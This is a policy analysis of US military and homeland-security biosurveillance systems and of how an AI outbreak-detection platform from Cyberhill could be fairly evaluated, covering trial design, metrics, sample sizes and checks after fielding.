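The Pentagon had comprehensive data on service members, and RAND rated the quality above that of typical public health surveillance, partly because military laboratories tested so many patients. The problems were in how the Pentagon used the data. The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center, the predecessor of today's surveillance division, had the best patient data and produced more than 1,000 recurring reports a year, but none routinely described the situation in close to real time. The Pentagon's medical intelligence center,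 a separate organization, was faster, scanning for 70 to 80 diseases in 165 countries every day.

RAND thought the staff shortage was probably the biggest obstacle. The new division responsible for bringing together the Pentagon's biosurveillance had seven people, and the whole center had 78 of the 134 it needed, according to a workload survey. The center had no classified terminals of its own. No official had authority over the whole effort, so nobody could move money from one part to another.

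The surveillance center sponsored the RAND study, which concluded that the center was well placed to be the hub and appeared to need more staff and better facilities. Those findings favor the sponsor, but the number of staff and the missing terminals are matters of fact, and the center's later history supports the complaint about speed. The center's successor now has a classified version of its outbreak map and started a daily early-warning email in May 2024, about 11 years after RAND pointed out the gap.

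### The Biosurveillance Portal

The Pentagon's chemical and biological defense acquisition office was already building a shared picture when RAND's report came out. Its Biosurveillance Portal began as a tool for US forces in South Korea. According to Anderson and colleagues, who worked in the office, the plan was to deploy it there in October 2014 and make it available worldwide two years later.

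US Special Operations Command wanted the global version. It had found that no existing system met its needs and gaps in information were delaying decisions at every level. Its troops often work in small groups far from military hospitals, so the command's interest makes sense. The developers expected other combatant commands to want much the same thing and planned to add their requirements.

The portal put several web applications in one window and drew on data from the surveillance center, the CDC, WHO and others. The developers worked in one-month cycles, delivered new functions every three months and asked users to test them. This is a sensible way to build software for analysts, and it resembles how DIU buys prototypes today.

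The first substantial trial was Able Response 2014, an exercise in which US, South Korean and Australian agencies practiced responding to a biological event. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the portal had proven effective as a communication tool. *Enhancing 'Whole-of-Government' Response to Biological Events in Korea* (2018), a later assessment of the exercise, agrees that the portal's role was to help agencies communicate, but recommends adding a tactical response to future scenarios to make them more realistic. The exercise could show that officials could exchange messages, but it was a weaker test of whether a shared picture would change what military units did.

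Sharing with allies remained difficult. Hann, an official at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, told DVIDS after an Able Response exercise that only US government users had access to the portal at the time.

The global version reached what the Pentagon calls initial operational capability in July 2016, slightly earlier than the developers planned. Its budget was small, with the Chemical and Biological Defense Program listing $1.8 million for it in fiscal 2018 and requesting about $4.5 million for 2020, much of it to update the software and its cloud hosting. The program trained users at the special operations headquarters attached to the regional combatant commands.

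*Global Biosurveillance Portal (GBSP)*, a JPEO-CBRND fact sheet from the first half of 2020, describes the portal as a "one-stop-shop" for following the Pentagon's response to COVID-19. Developers added 15 data layers to its map, along with dashboards from WHO and Johns Hopkins University. They also brought in users from the White House Medical Unit, the CDC and the office of the Joint Staff Surgeon, who advises the country's most senior military officers on health. Access for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, planned for July 2020, was ahead of schedule.

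These additions show that the software could change quickly. They also suggest that the portal had reached little of its obvious audience in almost four years, since the Joint Staff Surgeon's office, which is important to military health, joined only when the pandemic came. Putting two public dashboards in one window saves a few clicks, but readers still have to decide which case count to believe.

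No independent evaluation of the portal seems to be public, and its fate is unclear. In 2019 the Pentagon planned to finish it in spring 2020 and to move its upkeep into a larger group of chemical and biological warning systems in fiscal 2023. The surveillance division had created its own map, the Health Surveillance Explorer, in 2018, two years after the portal began running. In 2024 the portal was not among the main systems that the division's alert staff relied on. Most likely, a system designed around special operations never became essential to the health analysts, who preferred one they controlled.

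### The Biosurveillance Ecosystem

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's own project started after the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the Pentagon decided that biodefense should cover emerging diseases as well as weapons. Hann compared the portal to a ladder on which the agency would hang its applications, such as one that predicts the path of an outbreak.

*Biosurveillance Ecosystem Enhancement* (2017), a Defense Threat Reduction Agency notice to companies, described the cloud platform the agency had built. The government owned the platform, which had its own data sources, analysts' workbench and app store.

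The notice asked for a company to maintain and extend the Ecosystem. The company would also have to make it comply with IL2, the lowest of the Pentagon's cloud security levels, and prepare the documents for permission to operate. The developers had first shown the platform to disease surveillance specialists about four years earlier. Even with that approval, the platform could not have held the controlled information that military analysts use, which needs IL4. The agency also wanted no recurring license fees, which would rule out most commercial platforms like ServiceNow's.

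Two years later, the contractor, Digital Infuzion, gave an enthusiastic account of the platform in *Data Science, Analytics and Collaboration for a Biosurveillance Ecosystem* (Stark, Shah and colleagues, 2019). According to the paper, the platform drew on more than 170 data sources covering people, animals, crops, weather and travel. More than 700 approved users had access, and outside developers and others had produced over 50 applications. The platform ran more than 43 million calculations a day to look for unusual increases in over 500 diseases, and ranked the most significant increases in a table.

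None of these figures shows whether the platform helped anyone. Approved users, for example, may never log in. Even if only one calculation in a million produced a false alarm, the table would gain 43 of them a day. Stark and colleagues report neither the false alarm rate nor the share of real outbreaks it caught. They call the platform both "fully developed" and a "prototype", and its security certification was still in progress. The contractor based its own product, HARBINGER, on the work. There appears to be no public account of what happened to the government's version after that.

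Many of the functions in the 2019 account resemble those Cyberhill announced in 2026, including extracting facts from text, modeling outbreaks and giving users from different agencies a place to work together. AI now processes text far better than it did in 2019, but the earlier platform's slow security approval had little to do with how well it processed text.

### The National Biosurveillance Integration Center

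Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center within the Department of Homeland Security in 2007. It was supposed to combine data on people, animals, plants, food and the environment from across the government, spot dangerous events early and alert federal, state and local officials.

Other agencies never gave the center all it needed to do this. GAO reported in 2009 and 2015 that the center's purpose was unclear and that few partners took part in its work. GAO's *National Biosurveillance Integration Center Has Taken Steps to Address Challenges* (2023) recounts that laws and regulations had made it hard for the center to get raw data from other agencies. The center also wanted each partner to send a liaison, but few did. This is not very surprising, since an agency that lends a good epidemiologist loses that person's work and may get little back.

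The center took on a more modest and more useful role. It mostly summarizes public reports, federal data and private sources, and it produces a daily list of events around the world. Officials at 11 of the 12 federal agencies that GAO interviewed said they used these products along with other sources. Several said the summaries were particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when little was known about the disease. GAO's interviews included the military's surveillance division and its medical intelligence center.

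The figure of 11 out of 12 makes the center look better than it should, because GAO deliberately chose agencies that knew its products or worked with it. The center's own survey got too few responses to support broad conclusions about its users. GAO also found that the center's plans lacked clear performance measures and deadlines. One goal was to strengthen relationships with other parts of Homeland Security, but the plans gave no further details. The department agreed to set proper measures in future plans.

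### How much the software was to blame

The best-documented problems concern people and permissions, and they left two centers with too little of what the software would have needed to work with. The integration center lacked data because it faced legal barriers, which better software would not have removed, and had too few willing partners. In 2013, the surveillance center lacked staff, classified terminals and a single authority.

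Software was a larger part of the Ecosystem's difficulties. Security approval depends partly on how developers build a system, and the 2017 notice included requests for lower cloud costs and better handling of incoming data. The portal seems to have had too little demand outside the group that ordered it, although the evidence is indirect.

These judgments probably understate how much the software was to blame. Auditors and policy researchers tend to look at budgets, staffing and agreements, and they rarely watch analysts use the software. The two systems with the most ambitious software have no public evaluation. Analysts could have stopped using a slow or confusing tool without anyone recording why.

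Foreign news and public notices are a sensible starting point for Cyberhill because no agency can withhold them. AI could also reduce the work of matching fields and translating case definitions. But it can't obtain clinic records from a service that refuses to share them or make another agency send a liaison. If the Pentagon expects the platform to combine everything on DIU's list, someone senior will have to negotiate for the data while Cyberhill writes the code.

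### What the government is planning now

The Army presented its new biodefense strategy to reporters in September and October 2026. According to Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (2026), the Army wants to be able to fight and win in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035. It admits that COVID-19 exposed shortfalls in its defenses, and now wants biodefense to be a core part of preparing for war rather than a specialty.

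According to Vincent, the Army hopes to use AI to combine environmental, clinical, logistics, chemical, biological and intelligence data. The logistics data would be useful because a commander could check whether the medicine is in the camp. Officials told Defense One that AI might also advise on where to place forces and help counter enemy attempts to spread panic about an outbreak. This last use would need great care, since a false rumor and an accurate early report can look the same for the first few days.

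The Army is also buying portable sequencers, about the size of a printer, which read the genetic material in a sample. They work with a laptop that has no connection to the cloud and can identify a known threat or flag a new one in about a day, compared with weeks for a sample sent to the United States. Amina Zeidan, an Army microbiologist, said junior soldiers who are not microbiologists can run them unsupervised by following written protocols. A result in a day would help the commander at Camp Alder more than any improvement in translation, but somebody would still have to transfer it from the disconnected laptop to the shared picture.

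The strategy's predecessor, the U.S. Army's 2021 *Army Biological Defense Strategy*, also promised a common view, aiming for the Army to expand and share its scientific, medical and operational knowledge of biological defense. Officials said in October that the Secretary of Defense's office would soon issue a "biodeterrent posture" for the whole department. In testimony to Congress, George (2025) noted that the law requires the Pentagon to review its biodefense posture in 2026 and 2029. It is unclear whether the officials meant that review. Until the department's own plan is public, the Army can promise to coordinate with the other services but can't say exactly what department-wide approach they will follow.

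A second effort, software called CSC2, comes from the acquisition office that built the portal. The name is short for "CBRN Support to Command and Control", where CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The program began in 2022. *CBRN Defense, Computer Software, and Command Decisions* (Burkhalter, 2023) explains that CSC2 links sensors and feeds their warnings into the systems each military service already uses. A commander would see a hazard on the usual map, with or without a specialist on the staff. This is better than another website to log in to, and it may reflect what the office learned from the portal.

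CSC2 builds on two older programs, one that models how a hazard will spread and one that sends warnings to troops, according to JPEO-CBRND's *CSC2 moves full speed ahead on the software acquisition pathway*. Army Technology, a trade outlet, reports that the contractor V2X received a five-year, $50 million award as lead integrator, far more than the portal's known budget. At an Army software event in Colorado in June 2026, developers connected CSC2 to Lattice, a command system from the defense company Anduril (Danfelt (2026), in *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak*). The Army still planned rigorous testing before using such connections in operations.

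Serving everyone with one product is hard, even for a program with this much support. *An Operational Viewpoint for Acquisition* (Burkhalter, 2026) describes a team that has to satisfy five services with dozens of different missions. The team collects data on how people use its software so that it doesn't just follow the advice of the last soldier it spoke to. Cyberhill faces a similar risk if only a handful of analysts test its prototype.

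CSC2 is suited to a different problem from Cyberhill's platform. A chemical sensor can trigger an alarm within minutes, at a known place, and troops have to put on masks at once. A disease may take days to cause symptoms, and the first sign of an outbreak may be a newspaper article. Cyberhill's platform could assess the outbreak and CSC2 could show the result on commanders' maps, but nobody has announced such a connection.

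The Department of Homeland Security is planning its own biosurveillance work, separately from the Pentagon. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that biosurveillance is now among the top three priorities of the department's science and technology directorate. Julie Brewer, a senior official at the directorate, wants to integrate existing data and detect biological agents in the air or surroundings of high-risk places. The directorate already tests about 16 detection technologies at a time in New York's subway and may expand to cities such as Austin, Miami and Seattle. In May it asked companies about AI for biosurveillance, and in September it opened a prize contest.

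In 2015 GAO advised the Department of Homeland Security to do more groundwork before upgrading BioWatch, its system for detecting an airborne biological attack, because the department had trouble justifying the need for the system and establishing what it could do. Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center to integrate the data that Brewer wants to bring together, but Wilkinson's article doesn't mention the center.

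### One picture or several

The effort to give commanders one picture of biological threats will almost certainly produce several. Homeland Security protects American cities, while CSC2 protects troops from hazardous clouds and contamination. The Defense Health Agency considers itself the ideal biosurveillance hub for the Pentagon, but a different office is in charge of Cyberhill's project. No public plan puts one of these organizations above the others. Even if one organization were in charge, secrecy would require at least two versions of the picture.

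Commanders who rely on different pictures can make conflicting decisions in a crisis. Two commanders at neighboring bases might look at different maps on the same morning, and one might cancel leave while the other sends soldiers into town. Their staffs would then spend the day working out whose case count was newer. Maintaining four systems also costs more than maintaining one, and the same laboratories and ministries have to supply the same data to each.

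There are still good reasons to keep more than one picture. If two teams each catch 80% of outbreaks and make their mistakes independently, together they will catch 96%. If both read from the same AI-ranked list, they will probably both miss an outbreak that the software ranks too low, and the second team adds very little. A shared database also spreads every error to every reader, whether the error comes from a mistranslation or an intruder changing a number. With separate systems, someone can at least notice that two counts conflict and check them.

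Readers also need different information. The surgeon at Camp Alder needs to know which symptoms to look for, the regional command whether the exercise can go ahead, and an intelligence analyst whether somebody caused the outbreak. A single screen with all of this information would be too crowded for any of them to use.

The Pentagon could get most of the benefit of one picture by sharing the underlying records. Every system would use the same identifier for the Saro outbreak and keep the source and date of each case count, but each team would make its own assessment and design its own display. When two teams disagreed, the commander would see both judgments and the reasons for them. This requires much less agreement between agencies than a single platform does. It would also be a realistic goal for Cyberhill, which could include those identifiers in its records from the start.

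## Testing whether the platform works

Before commanders rely on Cyberhill's platform, the Pentagon needs to know whether it improves analysts' work. In March 2025, Cyberhill Partners promised an evaluation "in simulated threat environments" to measure the prototype's "real-time decision support and operational readiness". No results appear to be public, and the company's June 2026 release doesn't mention any tests.

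The promised measures are vague. "Operational readiness" could mean that troops are healthy enough to deploy or that the software is ready for daily use. Smith instead said the tests were meant to check how well the prototypes detect and mitigate health threats. Software can't mitigate an outbreak by itself, so those tests would have to include the people who act on its warnings.

### Comparing analysts with and without the platform

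A good test would give analysts the same cases with the platform and with their present tools. The same person can't work a case twice, because they would remember the answer. But two teams can swap tools halfway through:

| | First half of the cases | Second half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | Platform | Present tools |
| Team B | Present tools | Platform |

If Team A happens to have better analysts, they will raise the results for both sets of tools equally. The testers should assign the cases to each half at random and let the analysts practice on the platform first, since they have used their current tools for years.

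Suppose the trial uses 120 cases, 60 of which contain a real threat. If one analyst from each team spends two hours on each case, the trial takes 480 hours, or 60 hours for each of eight analysts. That is a reasonable amount of work for a decision about software that the military might use for years.

A third option would also be worth testing, in which analysts use their current tools plus an ordinary AI model that can translate and summarize. Otherwise, a good result might show only that AI helps, not that the Pentagon needs Cyberhill's platform to get that help.

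A fair test would compare the platform with the tools analysts have on the day of the test, because those tools are also improving. According to the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division, work on a new generation of ESSENCE, the military's system for monitoring clinic visits, began in October 2024 and includes better detection algorithms. Two months later, the existing version moved to the cloud and began taking in data automatically.

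### What to measure

Five measures would cover most of what the Pentagon needs to know, but each can mislead if used alone:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of warning gained | Date of the alert with present tools minus date with the platform | It leaves out threats that either side missed |
| Threats missed | Real threats with no alert by the end of the case | Analysts can avoid misses by flagging everything |
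| False alarms per analyst per day | Alerts about harmless events, divided by days worked | The number falls if analysts stop reporting doubtful events |
| Errors in finished reports | Wrong or unsupported statements found by outside reviewers | Short reports have fewer errors but may omit important facts |
| Time per report | Minutes from opening the case to approving the report | Careless checking saves time |

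Days of warning are especially easy to miscount because the average can leave out missed outbreaks. Suppose that analysts with their present tools raise the alarm 6, 4, 2 and 0 days before the official notices of four outbreaks, an average of 3 days. With the platform, they are 6 and 5 days early for the first two outbreaks and miss the others. The average for the outbreaks they caught is 5.5 days. But if each missed outbreak counts as zero days of warning, because the official notice arrives anyway, the average is 2.75 days, slightly less than with their present tools.

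Analysts can also raise the alarm sooner by accepting weaker evidence. The testers could prevent this by allowing both sides the same number of alerts per day.

The reviewers should not know which tools produced a report, so that they count errors fairly. The testers can also plant mistakes in some of the AI drafts, such as an undated case count, and record how many the analysts catch. This would show whether human review works, which a test of the software alone can't do. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that technical measures of military AI in general may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

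The Pentagon should set the passing criteria before the trial. Otherwise, officials could pick whichever measure came out best and call the prototype a success. For example, the Pentagon might deploy the alerting function only if analysts gain at least a day of warning without missing more threats or raising more false alarms. The drafting function could have its own limits on errors and time.

### How many cases are enough

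A perfect score in a small trial is weak evidence. If the platform misses a share *p* of threats and the cases are independent, its chance of catching all *n* threats in a trial is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the platform catches all 20 threats in a trial, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true miss rate is no higher than about 14%. With a true miss rate of 14%, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. If the platform catches all the threats in a trial of 60, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to about 5%.

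| Real threats in the trial | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Showing that the platform is better than the present tools can take even more cases. Suppose that analysts miss 12 of 60 threats with their present tools and 6 with the platform, and that 4 of those threats are missed both ways. The analysts then catch 8 threats only with the platform and 2 only with the present tools. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, or about 5% counting only splits that favor the platform. Halving the misses in a trial of this size is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, the 11% falls to about 1%.

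The cases must also differ from each other. Sixty versions of a cholera outbreak in the same port would provide little more information than one. According to the Department of Defense's research office, engineers can often test an ordinary machine under a few conditions and estimate how it will behave between them, but machine learning lacks a theory that would make such estimates reliable. A platform that handles cholera in Spanish and influenza in Arabic may still fail on cholera in Arabic.

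### Replaying past outbreaks

Testers can get cases by giving the software old news in date order and recording when it issues an alert. This takes few resources, and the articles contain all the confusion of real reporting. But a language model's training text may include later accounts of the outbreak. A recent model could recognize COVID-19 from reports of unexplained pneumonia linked to a seafood market in Wuhan, without assessing the evidence. Removing the city's name would hardly help, since the pneumonia and the market would still identify the outbreak.

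The best solution is to use outbreaks that began after the model's training data ends. Few of these are famous, but small outbreaks are common. During the Cobra Gold exercise in early 2024, for example, the surveillance division's reports included cryptosporidiosis, an intestinal infection, in Australia and a single case of H9N2 avian influenza from Hong Kong. Similar events from recent months would make good test cases. The testers could also ask the model about each outbreak without giving it any documents, and drop the case if it gives the correct outcome. This check is less reliable than using recent events, because the documents might prompt the model to recall an outcome it couldn't give without them.

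A replay also needs false leads, such as clusters of illness that looked dangerous but never became epidemics. If every example ends in an epidemic, software that always raises the alarm will get a perfect score. The articles must also come from an archive made at the time, because a web search today favors the reports that later proved important, and newspapers may since have corrected their first case counts.

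### Inventing scenarios

Invented outbreaks avoid the problem of hindsight and can include attacks that have never happened. Cyberhill's "simulated threat environments" are probably invented outbreaks. But scenarios reflect what their authors imagine. An author who expects an attack to cause a sudden wave of pneumonia will write that scenario, and the developers have probably prepared for it too. Few authors would have thought of an attack like the one in Oregon, where a religious commune contaminated salad bars.

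The military's own exercises are also limited as tests. Able Resolve, held from September 3 to 13, 2024, with participants in Hawaii and Australia, was meant to evaluate how Pentagon partners communicate during a global biological threat. Everyone at such an exercise knows that a threat is coming, so it can't show whether they would notice the first report of one in an ordinary week.

The testers could avoid this problem by hiding the invented reports in several weeks of real news, with nothing unusual on most days. People who haven't worked on the platform should write the invented reports. A language model could quickly produce hundreds of fake local news stories, but they might be clearer than real ones, which would make the test too easy.

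Some scenarios should include deception. Because the platform will read public sources, an enemy could publish false stories about an outbreak near a US base to disrupt an exercise. These scenarios would show whether the software counts 20 copies of one story as 20 independent confirmations. Other scenarios should include a real outbreak that a government denies, so that the software can't pass by discounting every unconfirmed report.

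### Running both systems on live news

In a live trial, some analysts would use the platform while others used their current tools on the same incoming news. Conditions would be realistic, including the low share of real threats in the news. The trial would also reveal practical problems, such as slow screens and sources that stop working.

But serious events are rare. The surveillance division wrote five executive summaries about major threats in 2024. At that rate, it would take 12 years to collect 60 such events, and there is about a 29% chance that none would occur during a three-month trial. Running the platform live is therefore much better for measuring false alarms and time per report than for measuring how often it misses serious events.

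It is also hard to know how many threats both teams missed, but comparing their lists gives an estimate. Suppose the platform team finds 50 threats, the other team finds 40, and 32 are on both lists. The platform team has found 80% of the other team's threats, so it may have found about 80% of all threats, which would make the total about 62. Together the teams have found 58, so both have probably missed about four. The number missed could be higher, because the teams read much of the same news and will tend to miss the same events.

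The teams shouldn't discuss their findings during the trial unless one of them finds a real threat to troops. That team should record the time and then warn everyone immediately.

Testing the platform requires more than one method. Recent small outbreaks are best for measuring how many days of warning it gives, invented scenarios are best for testing responses to an attack, and running it live is best for finding out whether analysts can use it every day.

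### How early news monitoring noticed past outbreaks

Systems that search the news have sometimes detected outbreaks before official notices appeared. Three well-known examples involve Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) and HealthMap, a Boston system that automatically collects outbreak reports.

| Outbreak | First signal | Official notice | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
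| SARS | GPHIN, November 27, 2002 | China's report to WHO, February 11, 2003 | 76 days |
| Ebola in West Africa | HealthMap, March 14, 2014 | WHO's announcement, March 23, 2014 | 9 days |
| COVID-19 | HealthMap, December 30, 2019 | WHO's first outbreak notice, January 5, 2020 | 6 days |

These gains are smaller than they look. The early SARS reports were in Chinese, and GPHIN could present its findings only in English or French. The system didn't produce an English report until January 21, which cuts the gain to three weeks. This is a good argument for Cyberhill's translation function, but automatic translation is now so common that it would give the platform little advantage over other modern tools.

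HealthMap's Ebola alert came a day after Guinean officials announced an unidentified deadly disease, when the virus had been spreading for about three months. Its COVID-19 alert came less than a day before Wuhan's health authority made a public statement, and the software rated the alert's importance at only three out of five.

These examples also can't show how often such systems fail. They are famous partly because the systems detected something, and they leave out the false alarms from the same days. A proper study would start with a complete list of outbreaks and check whether the systems detected each one.

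The Pentagon will have to choose one comparison date before it tests Cyberhill's platform. The surveillance division's executive summaries came out the same day as official confirmation because analysts wait for confirmation before writing them. The analysts may have mentioned the threat much earlier in a daily email or weekly update, so the test should compare the platform with their first warning of any kind.

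### The review of two Los Alamos tools

The surveillance division has already turned down two related tools from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. RED Alert helps analysts judge whether a disease is re-emerging in a country. AIDO (Analytics for Investigation of Disease Outbreaks) compares a current outbreak with similar past ones.

The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division says its alert staff and innovation staff reviewed the tools together and concluded that the tools had little to offer either group. The annual report doesn't describe the test cases, measures or reasons, so the problem could have been poor accuracy, outdated data or a bad fit with the work.

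The result doesn't show that Cyberhill's platform will fail, because the platform is meant to do much more than either tool. But the division was willing to reject software from a leading laboratory, which makes it a more credible judge than a contractor testing its own product. If the division reviews Cyberhill's platform, it should publish its verdict, test method and reasons so that other offices can tell whether the result applies to them.

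### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

The most relevant rulebook is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. Several of its requirements would suit the platform well:

- Testers must have an independent set of test data that the developers never see. It must include cases unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs.
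- They must test the software and its users together, including whether users notice and react to unexpected behavior.
- The program manager must decide which changes after fielding will trigger new tests.
- Testers must work to get contracts that give them access to the developer's training data and models.

The last requirement could be hard to meet if Cyberhill uses a commercial language model, because AI companies rarely share their training data. Testers would then have to rely mainly on the model's answers.

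A larger problem is that the manual excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text, until suitable testing methods mature. That would exclude the platform's drafting function and probably its translation function. The manual concentrates on systems that learn from labeled examples, so it would fit a conventional disease classifier much better. It is unclear whether the manual applies to a prototype bought through an "other transaction". Its general principles would still make a good test of the platform.

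These gaps apparently remained in mid-2026. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still listed the manual in July. In June, Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no AI testing policy newer than the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development. The log includes only major updates, so it may omit a smaller change.

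Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 strategy makes the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release a main criterion for future purchases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, including testing rules. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying barriers in areas such as testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

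There is a reasonable case for approving useful software quickly, because analysts lose time every day they wait for it. A translation shown beside the original article could be used after a short test, since analysts can compare the two or ask someone who reads the language. Automatic filtering needs a much longer test because nobody sees the reports it hides.

Under the same strategy, the department should also measure how new AI affects its missions, according to GAO's October 2026 review of responsible AI. Comparing analysts with and without the platform would measure that effect. But the Pentagon may struggle to find enough people to supervise such tests. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. By then the department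 had 378 reported uses of AI.

The operational test office has also lost staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its 2025 list, and that some remaining staff lacked expertise in their assigned programs. A small biosurveillance prototype is unlikely to be on that list, so the office running the project will probably do most of the testing, and it has an interest in the project's success. The surveillance division's analysts could provide a more independent check.

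### Checks after fielding

A test result applies only to the version tested. If Cyberhill replaces the language model, changes its instructions or adds a source, the platform may get better at one task and worse at another. Under the 30-day goal, Cyberhill could make such changes several times a year.

The Pentagon can't repeat a 480-hour trial for every change, but it can run a fixed set of old reports through each new version overnight. The set has to be large enough to show a decline. If it contains 300 real threats and detection falls from 95% to 90%, the new version will find 270 instead of 285, which is unlikely to be chance. With only 20 threats, it would find 18 instead of 19, which is too small a difference to show whether it had become worse. The testers should keep the set secret from the developers and add new cases regularly. They should also repeat the trial with analysts after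 a major change, because even a more accurate model could lead them to check less carefully.

*Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) reports that a June 2026 memo from President Donald Trump bars companies from altering AI models in military use without prior approval. This rule should make changes to the models easier to track, but the language used in the news can change too. When WHO renamed monkeypox "mpox" in November 2022, any filter that searched only for the old name would have started to miss reports. The manual calls such changes "data drift" and requires testers to make sure that somebody can detect them in time.

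Checking a random sample of the reports the platform leaves unflagged would rarely reveal a missed threat. If there is one among 9,881 unflagged reports, an analyst who reads 100 of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Analysts would do better to read the 100 reports that came closest to being flagged, along with a smaller random sample in case the ranking is wrong. They should also record every threat they first learn about from another source, because the platform may have missed it.

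Cyberhill should keep the previous version ready so that analysts can return to it if a new one fails. Each report should record which version helped produce it. If the Pentagon discovers that an update has been dropping the word "suspected" from diagnoses, analysts can then find the affected reports and warn the people who received them.
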